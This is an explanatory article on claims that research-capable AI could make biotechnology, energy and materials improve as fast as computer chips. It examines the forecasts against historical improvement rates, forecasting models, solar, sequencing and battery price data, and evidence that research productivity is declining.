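# Could AI bring Moore's-law-style progress to biotechnology, energy and materials?

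## What is claimed, and how exponential improvement works

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years for most of the past half-century. Medicines, power stations and building materials have also become better or cheaper, but mostly much more slowly. Since 2021, several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some researchers outside them, have argued that AI able to do research could make biotechnology, energy and materials progress as fast as chips have, or faster. If they are right, much of the work of ending hunger, curing disease and making spaceflight cheap might take years rather than the generations most people have expected.

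### Four versions of the claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known name in March 2021 with his essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. Cheap labour would drive the fall in prices. In a passage that Karpf later criticised in *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, Altman reasons that labour is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain. If robots build a house from materials mined on site, using solar power, he argues, the house costs little more than the rent of the robots, and robots made by other robots are cheap to rent. Altman also describes a "recursive loop of innovation", in which smart machines help people to make smarter machines and the whole revolution speeds up. Clark (2023) reproduced that passage for a mailing list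 in *Moore's law for Everything*.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a narrower and more definite forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He says the figure is a guess. It implies a speed-up of between fivefold (50 years in 10) and twentyfold (100 years in 5). Amodei mentions energy and manufacturing as fields that AI will change, but he writes mainly about biology, neuroscience, poverty, government and work.

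In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive "a century in a decade" of technological progress, and they judge this more likely than not. Their figure is an average across fields. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics to speed up less, because experiments there are slow or expensive. They point out that the average could reach a century in a decade with no progress in medicine. Readers therefore cannot assume that the figure applies to medicines or batteries.

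The most recent version of the claim is also the most modest. In a December 2025 notice, OpenAI advertised the ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", a fivefold speed-up. Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, repeated it at a conference in February 2026. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if we can truly accelerate science", the world would have the science of 2050 in 2030. By May, in the abstract of a university lecture, *Accelerating Science with AI* (Weil, 2026), he had added a "perhaps" and said that AI would not replace scientists. In October, Weil turned to the physical side of the problem. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his new company is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry.

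### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Altman's title borrows from Gordon Moore, who was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 when he noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. Moore guessed that this would continue for another ten years, bringing the count to about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling about every two years, which is now known as Moore's law. It is an observation about an industry rather than a law of physics. Chip makers also used it to set their research targets, which helped make the prediction come true. The cost of a chip factory has also risen exponentially, and since about 2010 improvement has fallen somewhat behind Moore's pace.

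Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If q(t) is the performance of a technology after t years, then

q(t) = q(0)·exp(kt),

where the constant k is the improvement rate. The doubling time follows from asking when exp(kt) equals 2. The answer is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by k, or 0.693/k. A doubling time of two years gives k = 0.347, and exp(0.347) is 1.41, so the quantity grows by about 41% a year. It is tempting to say 50%, since a doubling adds 100% over two years. But the second year's growth applies to a larger base than the first year's, and 1.41 times 1.41 already makes 2.

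By the same arithmetic, a price that halves every two years falls by about 29% a year. In Altman's picture, a house that costs $300,000 today would cost about $9,400 after ten years and less than $300 after twenty. Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over such periods. Doubling every two years multiplies performance by 32 in a decade, while doubling every 18 months, which people often mistakenly quote as Moore's law, multiplies it by about 100.

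Slow exponential improvement also adds up. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades and concludes that the 21st century was on course to eliminate most cancer even at the ordinary pace of science. A steady fall of 2% a year would leave 13% of the starting rate after a century. The 95% reduction that Amodei thinks possible would take nearly 150 years on that trend, so achieving it would require compressing somewhat more than a century of progress.

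The price of AI has fallen much faster than Moore's law. Altman's later essay *Three Observations* (2025) says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, which means it halves in under four months. In the essay's example, the price per unit of text fell even faster, dropping about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. This is good evidence that the thinking part of research could become very cheap, but it is not evidence about the price of steel, land or clinical trials.

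### Three claims that end in different places

The forecasts above mix three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The weakest is that a field improves exponentially, at a constant rate k. The second is that AI raises k about tenfold and k then stays at that level, so the field makes about ten years' progress in one. The strongest is that the speed-up compounds, with faster progress causing further acceleration, so k keeps rising.

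The example is a technology that doubles in performance every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year. The table shows its performance a decade later. To represent compounding, the example assumes that each year's discoveries make the next year's research 10% faster.

| Case | Progress in ten years, in years at the old pace | Performance after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential improvement | 10 | 2 |
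| One-time tenfold speed-up | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Tenfold speed-up that then compounds at 10% a year | 159 | about 63,000 |
| Compounding at 10% a year with no initial jump | 16 | 3 |

In a second decade, the one-time speed-up would deliver another 100 years of progress, while the compounding speed-up would deliver more than 400. The last row shows that compounding is not always the bigger effect. Without the initial jump, research that gets 10% faster every year takes about 24 years to reach ten times its old pace. A field with a real feedback loop could therefore see little benefit from it within a decade, and a field could also have a spectacular decade without one.

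MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same distinction between a step and a loop. They write that most new technologies multiply researchers' productivity only once, at best. A better microscope helps biologists find more, but those findings do not lead to a microscope that is better again by the same factor. They think AI may be an exception, because AI systems can work on improving AI, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop in AI software at roughly even. Their case for a century of progress in a decade does not depend on such a loop. Amodei also claims only a step. He thinks it very unlikely that a hundred years of progress in biology could fit into one year, because experiments take time and must often follow one another.

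The title and halving prices in Altman's essay describe steady exponential change, but its list of past changes suggests acceleration. Altman compares the present with the world of 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years ago, and finds a transformation in each interval. If those transformations are of similar size, the time needed for one has shrunk tenfold at each step, which a constant k cannot produce. Karpf, a historian of digital culture, adds that choosing 15 years makes the argument look stronger, because that interval is just long enough to include the arrival of the smartphone, while digital life changed rather little from 2011 to 2021. Steady exponential growth is enough, however, to support Altman's claim that the next hundred years will bring more technological progress than all the time since people first controlled fire. A quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling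 as in its whole earlier history, so the claim holds for every technology with a doubling time shorter than a century.

Speed-ups are also harder to measure in medicine than in chips, where transistors can be counted. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century squeezed into the decade after 1925 and find that the number of transistors on a chip rises a million-fold in four years. A million-fold rise is twenty doublings, which take forty years at Moore's pace, so the tenfold speed-up means a doubling about every two and a half months. Medicine as a whole has no comparable unit, so nobody can do this calculation for it. Amodei instead asks what human scientists would achieve unaided in the next hundred years, or what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. (CRISPR is a method of editing genes, and CAR-T is a cancer treatment that reprograms a patient's own immune cells.) That is a reasonable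 way to convey scale, but two people could disagree about whether a given decade of medicine had brought a century's worth of progress.

### From an idea to a met need

Even a century's worth of real discoveries would feed or cure people only after others had put them to use. Someone has an idea, others turn it into a technique that works, a company or a government turns the technique into a product that people can afford, and the product reaches those who need it. Each step has its own delays. Biologists knew of CRISPR as a feature of bacteria from the 1980s, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes at will. More and better thinking might well have shortened that wait. Nuclear power and supersonic flight were held back at a later step. Engineers had made both work, and Amodei blames regulation and misplaced fears for much of their limited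 use.

Suppose a new treatment takes ten years of research and then ten years of trials, factory building and distribution. If AI makes the research ten times faster and the other steps take as long as before, the treatment arrives after eleven years instead of twenty. Patients get it nine years sooner, which is a large gain, but the whole process is less than twice as fast.

The same issue arises in the dispute over Altman's robot-built house. Karpf blames the high price of homes in large cities on zoning rules, short-term rentals and wealthy investors, not on building costs. Altman's wording gives Karpf some support, since it assumes "land you already own" and so leaves out a cost that robots cannot reduce. Karpf is less convincing when he treats the matter as settled, because cheap construction would still help wherever land is plentiful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a technology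 enthusiast whose politics are opposed to Karpf's, reached a similar conclusion. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that technology lowers prices every year in lightly regulated sectors such as software and televisions, while prices in education, health care and housing keep rising because innovation there is "virtually forbidden".

Amodei accepts that developing a cure is not the same as eradicating a disease. He thinks medicine is better placed than most fields because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists. Some inventions also make the later steps easier. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, is far simpler to distribute than a treatment people need at every infection. Even so, he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he is less confident about economic growth there than about the science.

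### When the clock starts

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, not on the date of the essay. To count as powerful AI, a system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It must be able to do everything that a person working remotely can do with a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it must carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It doesn't need a body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners must have enough computing power to run millions of copies, which can work alone or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

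AI systems in late 2026 meet parts of this description. In September, an internal OpenAI system produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). Thousands of AI agents also went through data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Scientists use the company's models to search the literature and plan experiments as well, according to OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*. Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of the intelligence he has in mind. The mouse-brain work shows how much of the chain can remain afterwards, because the agents worked on measurements that laboratories had already made and produced a set of possible mechanisms for scientists to test.

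In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. His forecast for biology depends on powerful AI arriving, which may happen late or never, so a slow year for new medicines before then would not refute it. Weil's version is easier to check because it gives a date, 2030.

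## How fast biotechnology, energy and materials have improved so far

The effect of a tenfold speed-up depends on how fast a field is already improving. Genome sequencing and electric motors have both improved exponentially for decades, but ten years of ordinary progress makes sequencing about 19 times better and motors less than 1.4 times better. Several research groups have measured such differences using long records of price and performance, and some have tested how reliably past trends predict later progress.

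### Forecasting a technology from its own past

Trends differ widely even within energy. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares coal, nuclear power and solar modules (panels). The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two to three times more expensive as later plants opened. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330, from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. The comparison somewhat overstates solar power's advantage because it leaves out frames, wiring and installation, whose cost has fallen more slowly than that of the modules, and coal-fired power stations, which became considerably cheaper to build during the 20th century.

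Since 1980 the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year. To find out whether such a trend is a good guide to the future, Farmer and Lafond describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) − k + n(t).

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, k is the improvement rate and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation s. Without the shocks, cost would fall by the same percentage every year. Many technologies improve, or fall in cost, by a roughly constant percentage each year, though at very different rates, a pattern researchers call the generalised Moore's law. Shocks last in the random walk, so if a silicon shortage raises module prices this year, every later forecast starts from the higher price. The older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of past costs and treats a high price as a temporary departure from it.

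They tested the model by hindcasting, which means pretending to stand at some date in the past and forecasting what came next. For each technology they took six consecutive years of prices, averaged the five yearly changes to estimate k, projected the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared the projection with the real figure. Repeating this from every possible starting year for 53 technologies gave 6,391 forecasts. Apart from a correction for small samples, the model gives an expected squared error, for a forecast h years ahead from m yearly changes, of

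s²·(h + h²/m).

The term h reflects shocks that accumulate year after year. The term h²/m comes from the estimate of k, which is always slightly wrong, and the resulting error grows with each year of the projection. When k is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. A longer record shrinks the h²/m term, and the forecasts did improve as the two researchers used more changes, up to 16.

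The actual forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, once it is adjusted for the tendency of good years to follow good years. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly less than predicted. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically.

The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. The result for the remaining 53 is therefore that improving technologies tend to keep improving at a forecastable rate, not that every technology improves. The materials data are also old, since many of the chemical prices come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

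We can use these error sizes to estimate how soon a speed-up from AI would become visible. Solar's yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 15%. If its rate of improvement, k, rose tenfold from 0.10 to 1.0, the price would fall by 63% in the first year instead of 10%. That is six standard deviations from the trend, too large to mistake for luck. If k only doubled, the extra fall would take about 17 years to reach two standard deviations, even if we knew the old rate exactly. So in any field with a good price series, a century of progress in a decade would be obvious almost immediately, but a smaller speed-up could go unproven for a long time.

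### Measured rates, and estimates for everything else

Price per unit misses many improvements in quality, so Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, use measures that combine the factors buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar power. They study 28 technological domains, each a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, and estimate k by fitting an exponential curve to each domain's history. Computer processors improved by about 36% a year, genome sequencing by 29%, solar power by 9.5%, wind turbines by 9%, batteries by 7% and electric motors by 3%. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reprints the whole list, in which the highest rate is 65% for optical data transmission, and adds an estimate of 1.2 to 2.4% a year for the yield of American hybrid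 corn.

These figures depend on what researchers measure and when. The two research teams agree closely on solar power. But Farmer and Lafond find a k of 0.84 for DNA sequencing over 13 years of prices, nearly three times the listed rate, and 0.04 for Danish wind turbines, less than half the listed rate.

Most technologies have no long-term record of performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) point out that performance in clinical medicine, for example, has rarely, if ever, been measured over long periods. They used patents to estimate improvement rates instead. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, by the overlap of two official classification systems, which gave 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents each. They then calculated each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on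 a path of citations connecting other patents. To adjust for differences in patents' ages and in citing habits between fields, they compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network.

In the 30 domains with measured rates, for which Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data, higher average centrality goes with faster improvement. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to those domains and applied it to all the others. If X is a domain's average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated rate is

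k = exp(6.22X − 4.97),

multiplied by a statistical correction. A rise of 0.11 in X doubles the estimate.

The results range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment, to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201, about one in nine, improve faster than computer chips. The 20 fastest all depend on software. Medicines improve by about 7% a year. The domain covering enzymes and the copying and detection of biological molecules improves by 5.6% a year, the slowest rate among the 50 largest domains.

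Single estimates deserve little weight, but the broad ranking, with software at the top and simple mechanical devices at the bottom, is more credible. The patent method gives 8.8% for electric motors and 14% for combustion engines, while direct measurement gave 3.1% and 5.7%, although the boundaries of the domains differ somewhat. The 228.8% estimate is also far above any rate in the data used to fit the curve.

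The table combines these sources. Its rates are values of k, to be compared with 0.347 for Moore's law.

| Field | Rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Speed-up needed to match Moore's law | Gain from 100 years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 1.9 | none | 6 million billion times |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 | 1.2 times | 5 trillion times |
| Plastic blends (patent estimate) | 11.7% | 5.9 | 3.0 times | 120,000 times |
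| Solar power | 9.5% | 7.3 | 3.7 times | 13,000 times |
| Wind turbines | 9.2% | 7.5 | 3.8 times | 10,000 times |
| Medicines (patent estimate) | 7.1% | 9.8 | 4.9 times | 1,200 times |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 9.9 | 5.0 times | 1,100 times |
| Enzymes and gene chemistry (patent estimate) | 5.6% | 12 | 6.2 times | 270 times |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 | 11 times | 22 times |
| Aluminium (price only) | 2% | 35 | 17 times | 7 times |

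For most of these fields, matching Moore's law would take less than a tenfold speed-up. Solar power would have to improve about four times as fast as it has so far. Batteries would have to improve about five times as fast, which is the low end of the speed-up Amodei forecasts for biology. Electric motors and aluminium would fall short of Moore's law even if they made a century of progress in a decade.

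The last column needs more caution. Medicine has no single unit of progress, so nobody can say what becoming 1,200 times better would mean there. Solar power has a clear unit, but it is uncertain whether physical materials could ever become that cheap.

### When cost follows production

The formulas so far make cost depend on time alone. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found a different regularity: the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. If Y is cumulative production, Wright's law is

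C(Y) = C(1)·Y^(−α),

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit and α measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each doubling of Y multiplies cost by 2^(−α). A typical value of that factor is 0.8, according to McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. It corresponds to an α of about 0.32, and it means that the 200th unit costs 20% less than the 100th.

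Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, again by hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law just behind. The production figures explain why the two came so close. Output of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows as exp(gt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to exp(−αgt), which is a steady exponential fall with

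k = αg.

With α at 0.32 and cumulative production growing at a rate of 30% a year, k is about 0.10, close to the figure for solar modules. A price falling by 10% a year is therefore not enough to tell whether time or cumulative production caused the fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that cause and effect may even run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

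Which law is right makes little difference to an ordinary forecast, but it matters a great deal for the claims about AI. If costs fall because researchers and engineers learn more each year, AI that speeds up their work should raise k. If costs fall because factories make more units, extra thinking by AI does not lower them on its own, since somebody still has to order, build and install the units.

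With a typical α, a technology that follows Wright's law would keep up with Moore's law only if its cumulative production nearly tripled every year, growing almost 50,000-fold in ten years. AI might reduce the growth needed by raising α. For example, better analysis of each production run could let engineers learn as much from a thousand units as they now learn from ten thousand.

Wartime manufacturing offers the best evidence on how much production experience and time each contribute to falling costs, since governments ordered more weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. Lafond and others, in a study cited by Singh and colleagues, attributed roughly half of the fall in the cost of military goods during the Second World War to production experience and half to a trend over time. If the same split applied to solar modules, and AI made only the time-dependent half ten times faster,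 the overall rate of improvement would rise 5.5 times. Other researchers, whose work Lafond and colleagues discuss, found that some technologies improved rapidly before factories had made them in any quantity, so experience is not always necessary.

### Why some technologies improve faster

Chips, batteries and medicines all attract talented people and large budgets, so differences in talent and money are unlikely to explain the whole table. McNerney and colleagues look for the cause in design. In their model, a product consists of many components, and changing one of them affects d components in all, counting itself. An inventor picks a component at random, tries a new version of it and of everything it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. Success becomes rarer as d grows, because more parts have to turn out well together. After N attempts, the cost is proportional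 to

N^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost of a product whose parts are independent. If each change affects three parts, the cost falls by only about 20%, which is the typical figure in Wright's law. The total number of parts makes no difference to the long-run rate. What matters is how tightly they depend on one another, and where some parts improve more slowly than others, the slowest sets the pace of the whole.

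The model also implies that more research alone would bring only a limited gain. When each change affects three parts, ten times as many attempts lower the cost by the cube root of ten, or 2.15 times. Suppose AI multiplied the number of attempts per year by ten, and the number then kept growing at its old percentage rate. A technology that had been improving at solar's pace would eventually gain about eight years of progress, after which the old rate would return. AI could do better than this because the inventor in the model picks changes at random, but the gain would then come more from choosing attempts well than from making more of them.

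*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) attributes differences between fields to these interactions and to scaling. On interactions, it draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that designers cannot divide machines that carry power into independent modules as easily as chips that carry information. To transfer the most power, an engineer has to match the part that sends it to the part that receives it, so a change in one forces a change in the other. Limits on weight and size also force designers to make single parts serve several purposes. Designers spend much of their effort on side effects such as waste heat or the corrosion of battery electrodes. Software has few of these problems, and its designers deliberately keep modules separate, which is consistent with its ranking at the top of the patent estimates.

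Scaling is how a technology changes when designers make it larger or smaller. Each time chip makers shrank the transistor, it became cheaper and faster and used less power. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%, but nobody can double a furnace's size twenty times. Neither research team modelled medicines, but their reasoning suggests progress there would be slow too, because a drug has to work in a body full of interacting parts that no engineer can redesign.

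### Prices up to 2026

Solar module prices have fallen faster than their history suggested. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied from 2013, gives a middle forecast of about 25 cents a watt for 2025, in 2013 dollars. By 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling standard modules for around 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The improvement rate over those years was about 0.20, double the earlier rate, though the 2025 price is still within the method's range of likely error. Part of the fall came from a glut that left many manufacturers selling at a loss, so these prices may not last.

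Making solar cells more efficient is one way to make solar power cheaper, but efficiency has a known physical limit in cells made of a single material. Some particles of light carry too little energy to free an electron, while others carry more than enough and the excess is lost as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 that such a cell can turn at most about a third of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Mass-produced panels already convert more than a fifth, so even a perfect cell of this kind would produce only about 50% more electricity from the same sunlight. Cells that stack several materials can exceed this limit.

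Higher efficiency explains only a small part of the fall in solar prices. Efficiency rose from about 6% in the first practical cells of the 1950s to about 15% in typical modules in 2013, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the 2,330-fold fall. Cheaper materials and manufacturing account for the remaining factor of about 900.

The cost of materials and manufacture will also reach a floor. A square metre of panel produces a little over 200 watts in full sun and costs about $20 at 10 cents a watt. Another century at the old rate would cut that price by a factor of 13,000, to less than a fifth of a cent, which would not pay for the glass on the front. A century of progress in solar power would therefore have to include devices quite different from present panels, or savings in land, installation and storage, which now make up most of what a buyer pays for.

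Nuclear power shows that experts can misjudge a technology for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Part of the rise in cost came from making plants safer, a benefit that dollars per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure. When Farmer and Lafond wrote, the British plant at Hinkley Point was due to open in 2023. Its owner now expects to open it around 2030.

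The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by 2015, much faster than Moore's law would have predicted. In 2025 the lowest advertised price was about $100 or less, excluding staff and analysis. Taken at face value, these figures mean that k, the exponential rate of decline per year, dropped from about 0.8 before 2015 to about 0.25 afterwards.

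In fast-moving fields, a long exponential trend is usually a chain of S-shaped curves, as *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) describes for computing. Each new technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if another technique takes over in time. Improving a tool also doesn't guarantee equal progress in what it is used for. Reading DNA became about a million times cheaper in 25 years, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research did not rise to match.

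Lithium-ion batteries have one of the best recent records of improvement. The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to data presented by Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. That is an improvement rate of about 17% a year, well above the 7% that Benson and Magee found over a longer history of batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives the price as $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall to surplus factory capacity, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells. Only the last is a change in technology. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also lists better manufacturing among the causes.

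The average price of lithium-ion battery packs rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to BloombergNEF's survey of December 1, 2026. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price in the new survey as $111. BloombergNEF had forecast a further fall to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The increase was only the second annual rise since 2010, and packs still cost 92% less than they did that year, after inflation.

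A lack of ideas had little to do with the price increase. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (2026), reports that tariffs and local production raised the average pack price in North America by 16%, to $145, while the price in Europe fell by 4%. Tax changes raised prices slightly in China, which still had the cheapest packs at $88. The price of packs for stationary storage rose by 23% worldwide as demand soared, partly from AI data centres. The IEA found that lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier. The demand from data centres shows that an AI boom can make a physical technology more expensive in the short run.

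Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply, told Kothari that such disturbances typically do not change the trajectory over five or ten years. She expects prices to keep falling, but more gradually. The hindcasts give some reason to be less sure. In a random walk, prices don't tend to make up for a past setback, so the next forecast starts from $117.

### Whether more research would raise the rate

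Comparisons between fields seem to weaken the case for AI, which depends on far more research making a field improve far faster. Benson and Magee used patent counts as a sign of research effort and expected domains with more patents to improve faster. The correlation was 0.33, too weak to be statistically significant with 28 domains. Across all 1,757 domains, Singh and colleagues found a significant link, but the number of patents explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates of improvement.

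Other features of the patents predicted the rate much better. The best single predictor in Benson and Magee's study was the average number of citations a patent receives within three years, with a correlation of 0.76. Fast-improving fields produce inventions that others soon use. Singh and colleagues conclude that a field gains more from advances in other fields and from shared scientific knowledge than from its own effort. If they are right, AI that speeds up many sciences could do more for batteries than the same amount of AI working on batteries alone.

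Neither result shows that extra research would be wasted. Patent counts measure what researchers produce and file, which is a poor guide to the hours they spend. Fields also differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose doubling the research in any field doubled its improvement rate, but engines were ten times harder to improve than software. If both had the same number of researchers, engines would improve a tenth as fast, and a comparison across fields would show almost no benefit from research.

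The steady trends are just as ambiguous. A constant k over 40 years might mean that progress comes at a fixed pace however much people spend on it. It might equally mean that each further gain was harder to find and that a growing number of researchers offset this. Price records cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show how many people were doing the work. That requires comparing a single field's progress over the years with the size of its research effort.

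## Whether research itself has become less productive

Chip makers needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of transistors on schedule. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reached that figure by comparing the progress of several fields with the effort that went into them. They define research productivity by the equation

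growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

For chips, the growth rate is the yearly improvement in transistor density, which stayed at about 35% throughout the period. The four economists measure research effort by dividing the research spending of chip makers and their suppliers by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, so it includes spending on laboratories and machines. Effort rose 18-fold while density grew at the same rate, so each unit of effort achieved an eighteenth as much as before. That is a fall of about 7% a year, or a halving every ten years.

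They found declines in most of the other places they looked.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| American corn | Yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Medicines | New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | Output from given labour and capital | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

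Growth slowed in corn yields and in the whole economy, so research productivity there fell by more than research effort rose. The corn figure counts only research on seeds. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces the fall to about 12-fold. For cotton, productivity fell if only seed research is counted but rose slightly if crop protection is included. Results for medicine, measured by years of life saved, are also mixed. According to MIT Sloan, the productivity of cancer research fell by a factor of only 1.2 if effort means all published studies, but by 4.8 if it means clinical trials. Cancer research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a young line of research may get easier before it gets harder.

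The figure for the whole economy is the least convincing of the four. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets the same attention as before and improves at the same rate. Total effort then rises while the growth rate stays the same, so research seems to have become less productive. Bloom and colleagues studied individual fields largely to rule this out, and chips and corn show the decline even though effort there was not spread across more products. A 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by Nintil, a blog on the economics of science, applied the same method to Germany and China and found declines in both. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy compares the results with other researchers' evidence and mostly agrees.

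### What a tenfold speed-up would need

Steady exponential progress in the past therefore required growing research effort. In chips, effort had to double every ten years to keep the improvement rate, k, constant. If AI only replaced this growth in human effort, k would stay the same. AI would have to add more effort than that to raise it.

How much more research effort faster progress would require depends on why research gets harder. If researchers use up the easier ideas first, difficulty depends on how much they have already discovered. A chip industry moving at ten times its old pace would use up ten years' worth of ideas each year, so its research productivity would halve every year instead of every ten. To keep up that pace, the industry would have to increase its research effort tenfold at the start and then double it every year, reaching about 10,000 times the original level after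 a decade. If effort instead jumped tenfold once and then grew at its old rate, the first decade would bring about 35 years of progress rather than 100. The industry would eventually return to its old speed, about 33 years ahead of its old path.

If research gets harder simply as time passes, for example because rules and paperwork accumulate, the required increase in effort is far smaller. Productivity would halve once in the decade however fast the field moved, so a 20-fold rise in effort would be enough. The cause of the decline therefore matters more to the case for AI than its exact size.

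### Eroom's law

The best-known decline is in medicine. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst of the drug industry, and three colleagues published "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency". According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, their main finding was that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this Eroom's law, Moore spelled backwards. After nearly seven halvings, a dollar in 2010 bought about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950, adjusted for inflation. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the average cost of a new drug in 2010 at $2.17 billion, including failures.

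Munos (2009) found that drug companies' output had stayed essentially constant despite many attempts to raise it, and suggested that this might be the most that the industry's way of doing research can produce. However, the amount companies spent on each successful drug rose.

Eroom's law implies that the productivity of drug research fell more than 20-fold between 1970 and 2010, much more than the fivefold fall that Bloom and colleagues report for new drugs. The estimates differ partly because Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, which rose faster than prices in general, and partly because their series ends in 2014, after approvals had begun to recover.

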